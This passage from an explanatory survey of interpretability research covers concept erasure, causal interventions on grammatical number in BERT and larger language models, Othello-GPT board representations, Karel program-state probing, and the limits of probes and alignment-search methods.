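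Removing one direction is therefore enough to erase grammatical number from a set of hidden states. For 41 dependency labels, removing 40 directions is always enough, whereas the BERT experiment removed 738.

Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new states:

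h′ = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the hidden states. The matrix W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part in which the class averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original state.

In the invented example of the nearest noun, the plural states were (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the singular ones were (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The class averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so they differ only in the first number. Setting this number to zero would make the class averages equal and move the states by an average squared distance of 5. LEACE instead replaces the first number with the best linear guess from the second, which in this data is the second number with its sign reversed, so (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1) and (3, −1) becomes (1, −1). This also makes the class averages equal, but moves the states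 by an average squared distance of only 4.

After linear erasure, a non-linear probe can still recover the property. In the earlier four-state example, plural subjects gave (0, 0) and (1, 1) and singular ones gave (0, 1) and (1, 0), so both classes already have the average (0.5, 0.5). LEACE would change nothing, and an MLP probe could still classify every state correctly. The network's own non-linear layers might also recover the property, so *LEACE* includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases the property again at every layer.

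A linear score can still be informative if researchers judge it by something other than a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal class averages do not guarantee a chance-level AUC. Suppose that along some direction three singular states all have the value 0 and three plural states have the values −1, −1 and 2. Both averages are zero, but a rule that predicts "plural" for anything below −0.5 classifies five of the six states correctly.

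A drop in performance after linear erasure of a property can be evidence that the network used linearly encoded information about that property. If performance stays the same, the network may still be using the property in a non-linear form.

### Where BERT keeps the number of the subject

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues tested number agreement in 12-layer BERT. They used the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues and hid the verb.

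They used nullspace projection to erase grammatical number at either the subject or the hidden verb, in one layer at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
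| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Above layer 0, removing the same number of random directions never lowered performance by more than one point. The losses in the table therefore come from the specific directions the probes found. BERT relies on grammatical number at the subject in the lower layers and at the verb in the upper ones, so the information must move from the subject to the verb in between.

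The middle layers also show why a result is difficult to interpret when erasing information does no harm. By layer 7, a linear probe could extract almost all the number information from the hidden verb's state. But erasing that information in layer 7 or 8 did not hurt BERT's performance, probably because BERT could still obtain the number from other words in later layers.

Lasri and colleagues then blocked attention to find out how information from the subject reaches the hidden verb. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they prevented only the verb from attending to the subject, and by up to 40 points when they prevented every word from attending to it. Most of the information therefore seems to reach the verb through other words. Blocking attention in only one layer had almost no effect in either case.

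They also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the directions found on verbs did no harm at the subject, and erasing those found on nouns did no harm at the hidden verb. A single linear probe trained on both nouns and verbs could still predict number perfectly, but erasing its directions affected BERT only at the subject and had little effect at the hidden verb. A probe can therefore extract a property accurately from a state without finding the directions that the network uses there.

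### Reversing the number

Removing information about a property can at most reduce a network to guessing, and general damage can do the same. A stronger test is to reverse the property and check whether the network reliably produces the opposite output. Hao and Linzen (2023) ran this test on the 12-layer BERT in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*.

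They ran nullspace projection for eight rounds on the hidden states of subjects, which gave eight directions b₁ to b₈, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. They then changed the hidden states by

h′ = h − α Σ (h · b_j) b_j

The formula erases the part of the state along these directions when α = 1 and reflects the state to the opposite side when α = 2. In the earlier example, erasing number from (1.0, 0.5) gave (0.4, 0.8). Setting α = 2 subtracts the same amount again, which gives (−0.2, 1.1) and lowers the probe's probability of "plural" from the original 0.82 to 0.18.

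The test sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The author that the teacher admires is happy", and BERT had to choose between "is" and "are". It originally chose correctly 91.7 percent of the time. After the researchers changed the states of all words in layer 8, with α = 5, it chose wrongly 84.6 percent of the time. General damage would bring accuracy down to only about 50 percent, so it could not explain this result. Earlier interventions of this kind had much weaker effects. The one on an LSTM, for example, corrected only a minority of the model's errors.

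Changing only the subject's state in layer 8 reduced accuracy to 57.5 percent. Accuracy fell no further because some sentences contained a second clue. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. For these sentences, changing the subject's state had no effect, even when the state of "admires" was changed too, because BERT had already spread the information to other words. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only the subject shows its number, and changing its state in any layer up to the sixth reduced accuracy almost to zero.

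In layers 10 to 12, the directions found on subjects had no effect, even when Hao and Linzen applied them to every word. However, reversing directions found at the position of the hidden verb in layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6 percent. BERT therefore still used a linear code for number in that layer, and the first attempt had failed because it used the wrong directions, which fits the separate codes for nouns and verbs. Hao and Linzen accept that their method cannot prove that BERT does not use a linear code for a property, since nullspace projection may miss it.

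They obtained similar results with 25 other BERT models that started training from different random weights. They also checked for side effects by changing words other than nouns and verbs. This did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, whereas the same kind of change in eight random directions multiplied its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 53. The test did not measure side effects on other nouns, which are the most likely to affect agreement.

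### One direction in larger language models

The same kind of control is possible in much larger models that generate text from left to right. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion), and measured each model's preference for plural verbs by adding its output scores for "are" and "were" and subtracting those for "is" and "was".

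Schiffman did not train a probe. A direction in the hidden states can matter only if the states vary along it and the verb score responds to it. For every pair of prompts i and j, he therefore calculated

h_i · g_j

where h_i is the hidden state for prompt i, measured from the average, and g_j is the gradient of the verb score for prompt j. This product estimates how much the score for prompt j would change if its state moved by h_i. A standard matrix method, the singular value decomposition, then finds the directions that contribute most to these products.

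In all six models, one direction in a late layer stood far above the rest. Schiffman tested it using the AUC, the chance that a plural prompt produces a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular prompt does. With only this direction left in the hidden state, the AUC was at least 0.91 in every model. Reversing the direction lowered the AUC to 0.10 or less. After "The key next to the cabinets", the reversal lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

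Removing the direction reduced the AUC to 0.25 or less. This is below the 0.50 expected if the model had lost all information about number, so the rest of the state must have favoured the wrong verb. Attractors in the prompts are a possible cause.

The method searches for a direction that affects the verb score, so we would expect changing that direction to change the verb. In a late layer, the direction might represent "produce a plural verb" rather than "the subject is plural". Schiffman's best evidence for a broader role comes from steering the models continuously as they generated longer texts. GPT-2 Medium produced "all men is created equal, that they is endowed by their Creator". The errors also affected verbs outside the four in the score, such as "has" and "have", but these are still verb forms, so they don't fully separate the two interpretations.

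In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found features for both interpretations in Pythia-70M. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a few active features from a much larger set. Some features marked plural nouns or plural subjects, while others promoted plural verbs. Removing the plural features from a subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them made it produce plural verbs. The singular features had less influence, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default, as the LSTM did. They report similar results for models from the Gemma and Llama families. Some features in Pythia correlated with plural nouns but had no effect on the verb.

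### Directions that carry over to new words and languages

A direction might work only because it is tied to the words in the training sentences. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested this on two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts both images and text. They first found directions for grammatical number using ordinary nouns. Then they added two new nouns, one for a single imaginary creature and one for several, and trained only the vectors for these words.

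In one condition, the captions for the two words were identical and only the pictures showed which word was plural. In the other, the model learned from text that showed whether a word was singular or plural. In both conditions, the models chose the right verb for the new nouns more often than chance, though less often than for real nouns.

The interventions found beforehand also worked on the new nouns. One added the weight vector of a linear probe, multiplied by 50 or −50, to the hidden state, and three others used different methods to choose what to change. All four moved the model's preference in the expected direction, and it made no significant difference whether the model had learned the noun from pictures or text. The most effective method was distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to change the output, whereas a probe is trained only to predict a label.

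In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to test whether languages share a direction. They studied fifteen languages, four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, and three grammatical patterns, including number agreement. Some tests did not apply to every language, since Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number.

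The method needs pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". If b is a hidden state from the first sentence, s is the matching state from the second, and a is a direction of length 1, the new state is

b + (s · a − b · a) a

The state keeps everything from "The man near the cabinet" except its position along the direction *a*, which comes from the plural sentence. Training adjusts *a* until the model prefers "are" after this swap. The researchers then used the same direction to change sentences in other languages, without further training.

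Directions learned in one language had a much larger effect on the same grammatical pattern in other languages than on two controls. One control paired the sentences with irrelevant continuations, such as "dog" for the singular and "run" for the plural. The other applied the direction to a different grammatical pattern. The controls test whether a direction trained to change the output works only by disrupting the model in some general way.

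For number agreement, the position where intervening was effective moved from the subject in early layers to the last word before the verb in later ones, as in BERT. Directions transferred better between languages with more similar grammar. The amount of text in a language explained little of the transfer in the one model for which the researchers could check this. However, the sentences came from fixed templates. The researchers also measured success by the change in relative probability, so transfer doesn't necessarily mean that the model switched to the other verb form.

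Boguraev and colleagues chose this method over sparse autoencoders partly because other researchers had found that sparse autoencoders produce seemingly interpretable features from untrained models, and different features from one training run to the next. Their method shows that a direction affects agreement, but they note that it doesn't reveal the complete mechanism.

### When removal does nothing but reversal works

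Erasing and reversing the same directions can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model uses them. Schiffman also studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". In each of the six models, he found a group of 7 to 21 directions at the last word. Reversing these directions made the model choose the wrong name almost every time, but removing them left its choice largely unchanged.

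The models could apparently get the same information from elsewhere, so if he had only removed the directions, he might have concluded that the models did not use them. When he removed directions at both the last word and the second mention of "John", the AUC fell to between 0.53 and 0.69, close to chance. The smallest groups of directions that worked had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, while 6 to 51 dimensions alone were enough to preserve the correct choice.

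Schiffman found a possible cause of such redundancy in small transformers that learned modular addition. As training continued, the number of dimensions sufficient to solve the task stayed about the same, but the number he had to remove to make the model fail grew, because the models were storing the same calculation in many equivalent forms.

### Testing the interventions themselves

An intervention meant to change the subject's number may also change something else, such as the number of an attractor. This is especially likely if the direction came from a probe, because a probe can mix a property with a correlated cue. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby et al., 2024) proposes measuring such problems with two further probes, trained on separate data, that check the hidden state before and after the change.

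Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the target property. If the intervention should make the subject plural and a probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. The second measure is how far the intervention left another property unchanged. Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, but it is unrelated to control tasks, so "preservation" is a clearer name. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the change in the probabilities from that property's probe to the largest possible change.

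Suppose the second property is the number of the nearest noun, and a probe assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to "no such noun", "singular" and "plural". After the intervention, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so 0.3 has moved from "singular" to "plural". The largest possible shift is 0.9, so preservation is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × preservation / (completeness + preservation)

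In this example, the harmonic mean is 0.77. It is close to zero if either value is. An ordinary average would give a score of at least 0.5 to an intervention that does nothing, because such an intervention has perfect preservation.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses these measures to compare four interventions on the last layer of two models. The table shows the results for Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, where the second property was the grammatical number of the most recent noun in a prepositional phrase.

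| Intervention | Llama 3 8B: completeness | Llama 3 8B: preservation | Llama 3 8B: reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Pythia-70M: preservation | Pythia-70M: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection with linear probes | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| One gradient step against a probe | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Several gradient steps against a probe | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
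| Gradient of the model's own verb scores | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Reflection is essentially the method that Hao and Linzen used on BERT. On Pythia-70M, it reversed the subject's number almost perfectly but also greatly changed the second probe's output for the other noun. If the verb then changed, it would be unclear which change was responsible. The gradient methods, which resemble the LSTM intervention, reversed the number less completely on both models. These results don't carry over directly to the older experiments, which used other models and often earlier layers.

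Khorasani and colleagues developed the most reliable method, which moves the hidden state in a direction found without a probe. To make a model prefer "are" to "is", the method uses the direction that most increases the score for "are" minus the score for "is". In the last layer, this direction is the output weights for "are" minus those for "is".

The method changes the verb by design, so it is a good way to control a model but weak evidence about how the model works. The same calculation would give a direction for any two words, such as "is" and "banana", whether or not the model represents a property that distinguishes them. The experiment adds the finding that moving towards "are" also makes a separate probe classify the subject as plural.

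The reliability scores are also limited because they cover only one other property, so an intervention could score well while damaging many others. The scores depend on probes trained only on ordinary hidden states, and these probes' predictions may be wrong for altered ones. Researchers did choose training data in which the two properties were roughly independent, which makes it harder for a probe for one property to rely on the other.

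Altered states can be very different from anything the network produces on its own. With α = 5, Hao and Linzen reversed a state's position along the number directions and made it four times as large. For the invented state (1.0, 0.5), this gives (−2.0, 2.0), and the probability of "plural" falls to 0.002. Later layers might respond to such an extreme value even if ordinary differences along the same directions had little effect on them. Hao and Linzen found the same pattern, with weaker effects, at smaller values of α, which makes this explanation less likely for their result.

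Distributed alignment search avoids extreme values because it takes the position it inserts from a real sentence. But the resulting state may be one that no ordinary sentence produces. For example, it can have the position of "men" along one direction and that of "man" along every other, including any that also encode number.

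## Do probes find the state of a game or a program inside a transformer?

Board games let researchers extend the test they first ran on bracketed sums to a much richer state, since a position has dozens of separate parts. The rules determine the exact position after every move, so researchers can label every hidden state correctly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the game Othello.

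### Othello-GPT

Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre, and the two players, black and white, place discs on empty squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its colour depends on the whole game and not just on who placed it.

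Othello-GPT has eight layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in its design reflects the shape of the board or the rules. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

The top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move in 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To check whether the model was just memorizing games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without the games that began with it. That version's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

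They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time.

| Network | Linear, layer 1 | Linear, layer 4 | Linear, layer 7 | MLP, layer 1 | MLP, layer 4 | MLP, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 25.5 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
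| Championship games | 24.2 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 12.8 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| Random games | 21.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Training the network barely helped the linear probes, but in layer 7 it cut the MLP probe's error from 26.2 to 1.7 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, repeats the usual worry that the MLP probe may have computed the board itself. The same kind of MLP failed on the untrained network, which is evidence against this. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a trained network might store the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

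The stronger evidence comes from interventions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked one square in a position, such as a white disc, and changed the hidden state x until the MLP probe classified the disc as black:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss when the altered board is the correct answer, and α is the step size. They repeated the change in every layer from the fourth onwards, because otherwise later layers used unedited information and partly restored the original board.

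The researchers compared the altered board's N legal moves with the model's top N predictions, and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. Over 1,000 positions, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 tests, using altered boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned from games that reached these boards, so its later layers probably calculate legal moves from the contents of individual squares.

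### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained network and found that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is, so a black disc is "mine" at one step and "yours" at the next.

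| Probe and labels | Accuracy on the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0 |
| MLP, black/white/empty | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6 |

A disc's color depends on whether it is "mine" or "yours" and on whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it fails even if the hidden state contains both, as in the earlier four-state example of singular and plural subjects. An MLP can learn the product, which is why it succeeded with the original labels.

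The relative labels also suit Othello because both players follow the same rules, so a model that uses "mine" and "yours" needs to learn those rules only once. Some of Othello-GPT's attention heads attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden state. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, close to the result of the earlier method with an MLP probe. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

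A failed linear probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. But relabeling needs limits, because a sufficiently complicated label could perform computation that is then wrongly attributed to the network. The Othello relabeling is simple enough, since converting one set of labels into the other requires only knowing whose turn it is.

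Relabelling won't make every failed linear probe succeed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a layered, clearly non-linear "onion" form.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) supported the earlier finding that a model can learn the board from moves alone. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99 percent accuracy, and found that the features were very similar across models.

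### Moves that don't wait for the board

From about move 30, Othello-GPT's predicted moves are often all legal at an earlier layer than the one where probes can recover the full board. Nanda and colleagues found this by comparing the first layer where the predictions were all legal with the first where the probes got all 64 squares right. The same was true when they counted only the squares needed to make the moves legal. This suggests that the model doesn't always compute the board before the legal moves, since the board should then be complete in an earlier layer.

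The researchers suspect that the model also uses shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the model's internal representation of the board in late positions still cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to combine this representation with other methods.

The model may also update the board piecemeal. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe a 2024 study that traced flips to individual neurons and, in its title, called the result a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, became active after a move trapped discs, and it changed the model's representation of those discs. Many narrow rules can still produce an accurate board, so this finding is compatible with the probing results, but it makes it less likely that the model learned one general rule for flipping discs.

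Cao and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which Othello-GPT trained on championship games could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games didn't have this problem. Evidence that one network represents the board therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another with the same design.

Their own experiments probed for the rules of the game rather than the state of the board. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make. They also tried a detector that needs no labels and flags unusual changes in the distance between successive hidden states. Its AUC for illegal moves was about 0.68, better than chance but far from reliable. They did not test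 whether changing the hidden states along the probes' directions would make the model break the rules.

A network trained only to predict the next move may represent the whole Othello board because some squares that have no bearing on that move will matter later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training gives it no incentive to prepare information for later predictions. Probes extracted the board much less well from the myopic model. This fits the idea that preparing for later moves helps to create the board representation, but the myopic model also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, which could also explain the difference.

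### The state of a running program

Jin and Rinard (2023) applied the same idea to computer programs in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version had five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The researchers trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 such texts. The model never received the intermediate grids produced as the program ran. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new sets of grids.

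Jin and Rinard used probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probes took as input the model's hidden states, averaged over all layers, as the model wrote each command. In the second half of the model's training, the geometric mean of the three accuracies rose together with the share of correct programs, and the two were strongly correlated (R² between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the probe).

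The hidden states might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, in which case an MLP probe could learn to run the program itself. Random labels like Hewitt and Liang's wouldn't test for this, because they would destroy the connection between a sequence of commands and its result.

Jin and Rinard instead changed what the commands meant. In one control, they swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". In the other, they gave every command a new meaning, so that "turn right" meant "move forward" and "pick up a marker" meant "turn right". They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new robot states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, the probes should have learned the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

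| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe scored best with the original meanings, so Jin and Rinard rejected the idea that the hidden states contain only a list of commands. But the scores for the changed meanings were still high. The two-layer MLP scored only 1.7 points lower when left and right were swapped, so the probe can evidently compute much of the answer itself.

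The two controls are biased in opposite directions, so it is hard to tell how much of the original score comes from the model. Swapping left and right mostly produces a mirror image of the original path, so a probe could work out the new state from a representation of the old one, which makes the gap between the original and control scores too small. The second control may make the gap too large because its task is harder. Four of its five commands turn the robot, compared with two in the original language, so the direction changes more often.

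The training texts could also favour the original meanings because each one includes the final grids, which come from running the program under those meanings. If a hidden state retained the robot's final position, that would help a probe predict nearby steps under the original rules, even if the model had not followed the program step by step.

The probes could also predict states that the program had not yet reached. For the state two commands ahead, the two-layer MLP scored 77.3, while repeating the true current state would have scored 75.6. For the state one command ahead, repeating the current state did better (83.9 against 79.2). Jin and Rinard take the probes' ability to predict future states as a sign that the model encodes what it will write next. They changed the labels but not the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the robot's state to choose its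 next command.

### Two ways to track a rearranged set

In the Othello and Karel experiments, researchers looked for the state without specifying how the network computes it. In their permutation experiments, Li, Guo and Andreas also distinguished between two algorithms that produce the same state: the doubling algorithm and the variant that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even.

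Three objects can be arranged in six orders. Three of these require an even number of swaps from the starting order, and three require an odd number. Knowing whether the number is even or odd therefore raises the chance of guessing the correct order from one in six to one in three. In models of the odd-or-even type, a linear probe gave the correct order a probability of about one third after roughly the second layer, as expected if only this information was available.

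Probing for the order alone doesn't distinguish the two algorithms in later layers, because the probe's accuracy grows in roughly the same way in both. Probing for parity (odd or even) does distinguish them, because that probe succeeded in early layers of one type of model but only in the last layer, or not at all, in the other.

The second failure also shows that a linear probe can miss information that a hidden state contains. A hidden state that identifies the final order also determines whether the number of swaps is odd or even. If the six orders lie at the corners of a hexagon, alternating between odd and even, a straight line can cut off any one corner, so a linear probe can identify each order. But no straight line separates all the odd corners from the even ones, so a linear probe can't tell odd from even.

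For the interventions, Li, Guo and Andreas ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. Within one layer, they copied the hidden states at every position up to a chosen point from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. As expected under both algorithms, they had to copy an exponentially longer stretch in deeper layers to affect the answer, because information about the first rearrangement had already moved to later positions.

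The difference appeared when the two sequences led to answers from different groups, one odd and one even. In the middle layers of the odd-or-even models, copying a long enough stretch transferred the rest of the answer but not its group, so the model gave an order from the wrong group. The probes had located the odd-or-even result in early layers, and the interventions showed that the model used it separately from the rest of the answer.

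Other evidence supported the same division. Only the odd-or-even models had attention heads that focused on rearrangements with an odd number of swaps. On sequences longer than those in training, these models could still get the group right after they had begun to get the order wrong, whereas the other models started getting both wrong at the same length.

Training could also push a model towards one algorithm. Models first trained to predict only whether a rearrangement was odd or even later used the odd-or-even algorithm. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any model tracked the rearrangements one at a time, although in theory they could have done so for short sequences. It is still unknown whether language models use either algorithm to track situations described in ordinary text.

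### Accurate predictions without the underlying rules

A network may represent a state without relying on it when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training networks further on small new datasets and examining how they generalised. They call the method an inductive bias probe, but it doesn't train a classifier on frozen hidden states.

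For one experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and the sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance. The researchers trained the model further to predict this force and then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

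Johannes Kepler predicted the paths of planets before Newton, without calculating forces, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned Newton's law in particular. The result shows that the model didn't use the masses and distances in the right way after further training, but its hidden states may still contain them.

Vafa and colleagues also tested five kinds of network on Othello. They assigned each board position a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the networks further on a small number of examples. Two scores, each with a perfect value of 1, summarise the results over many such datasets. The first is high if the network gives the same answer for different games that lead to the same board. The second is high if it tends to give different answers for different boards.

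Pretraining the transformer to predict moves barely changed the first score (0.70, compared with 0.71 for a network that started from random weights) but lowered the second from 0.84 to 0.62. The second score also fell for the other four kinds of network. The networks treated different boards as the same, especially boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. In their words, it recovered "enough of" the board to calculate the next moves.

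Vafa and colleagues' test measures something different from the probes that extract almost every square from Othello-GPT, so the results need not conflict. A linear probe has thousands of labelled games from which to find the board among everything else in the hidden state. In the test, a network sees only a few examples and can generalise from any feature that fits them, such as the set of legal moves or the order of play. Warstadt and colleagues had found the same gap in language models, which represented grammatical features but tended to generalise from surface ones when the training data allowed both. The networks also differed. Those in Vafa and colleagues' study chose legal moves about 90 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for Othello-GPT, so they may have represented the board less completely.

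Vafa and colleagues argue that an ordinary probe can't show which state a model uses when several different states can be predicted from the same hidden states. That is true of a probe alone. The interventions on Othello-GPT show that the model uses the contents of squares to choose moves, but not that it would use them for any other task.

### When a flexible map fits any algorithm

Interventions can also mislead if the method for finding them is too powerful. Distributed alignment search, for example, rotates the hidden state so that some coordinates stand for a variable in a proposed algorithm, then swaps these coordinates between two inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if any reversible function can replace the rotation.

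They proved that a perfect match then exists between any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always give different hidden states, and that in every layer some hidden state can produce each possible output. The reason is easier to see in two steps:

1. Every input has its own hidden state, so the function can identify the input and write the algorithm's variable into the chosen coordinates, even if the network never calculated it.
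2. After the swap, the function can turn the new coordinates into whichever hidden state makes the network give the answer that the algorithm requires.

The theorem shows only that such a function exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the two names are repeated. With a non-linear function, interventions on untrained models almost always produced the output the algorithm predicted, although these models couldn't do the task. For the largest model, the match was nearly perfect throughout training with the non-linear function, but with a rotation it became nearly perfect only at the end and roughly followed the model's accuracy.

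The non-linear functions failed on test sentences containing names absent from their training data. They had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable. Testing on new words is therefore useful here, as it is with ordinary probes, although the theorem does not cover how well a learned function generalises.

Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to the unresolved debate about how complex a probe should be. Their results incline them towards linear functions, but they say they can't justify this preference formally. Experiments give it some support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in August 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that uses a variable in non-linear form, although some variables need several linear dimensions.

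The problem affects the Othello interventions less directly. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to label squares, never to change the model's moves, and then added a fixed direction to the hidden state. This method is much less able to calculate the right moves itself than a flexible function trained on the output.

Even a search restricted to linear functions can connect a feature to an output that it doesn't normally affect. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that this can happen under certain conditions and demonstrates it in experiments. In one case, the search produced an edit that made the gender of the subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although replacing "king" with "queen" in an ordinary English sentence leaves the number of the verb unchanged.
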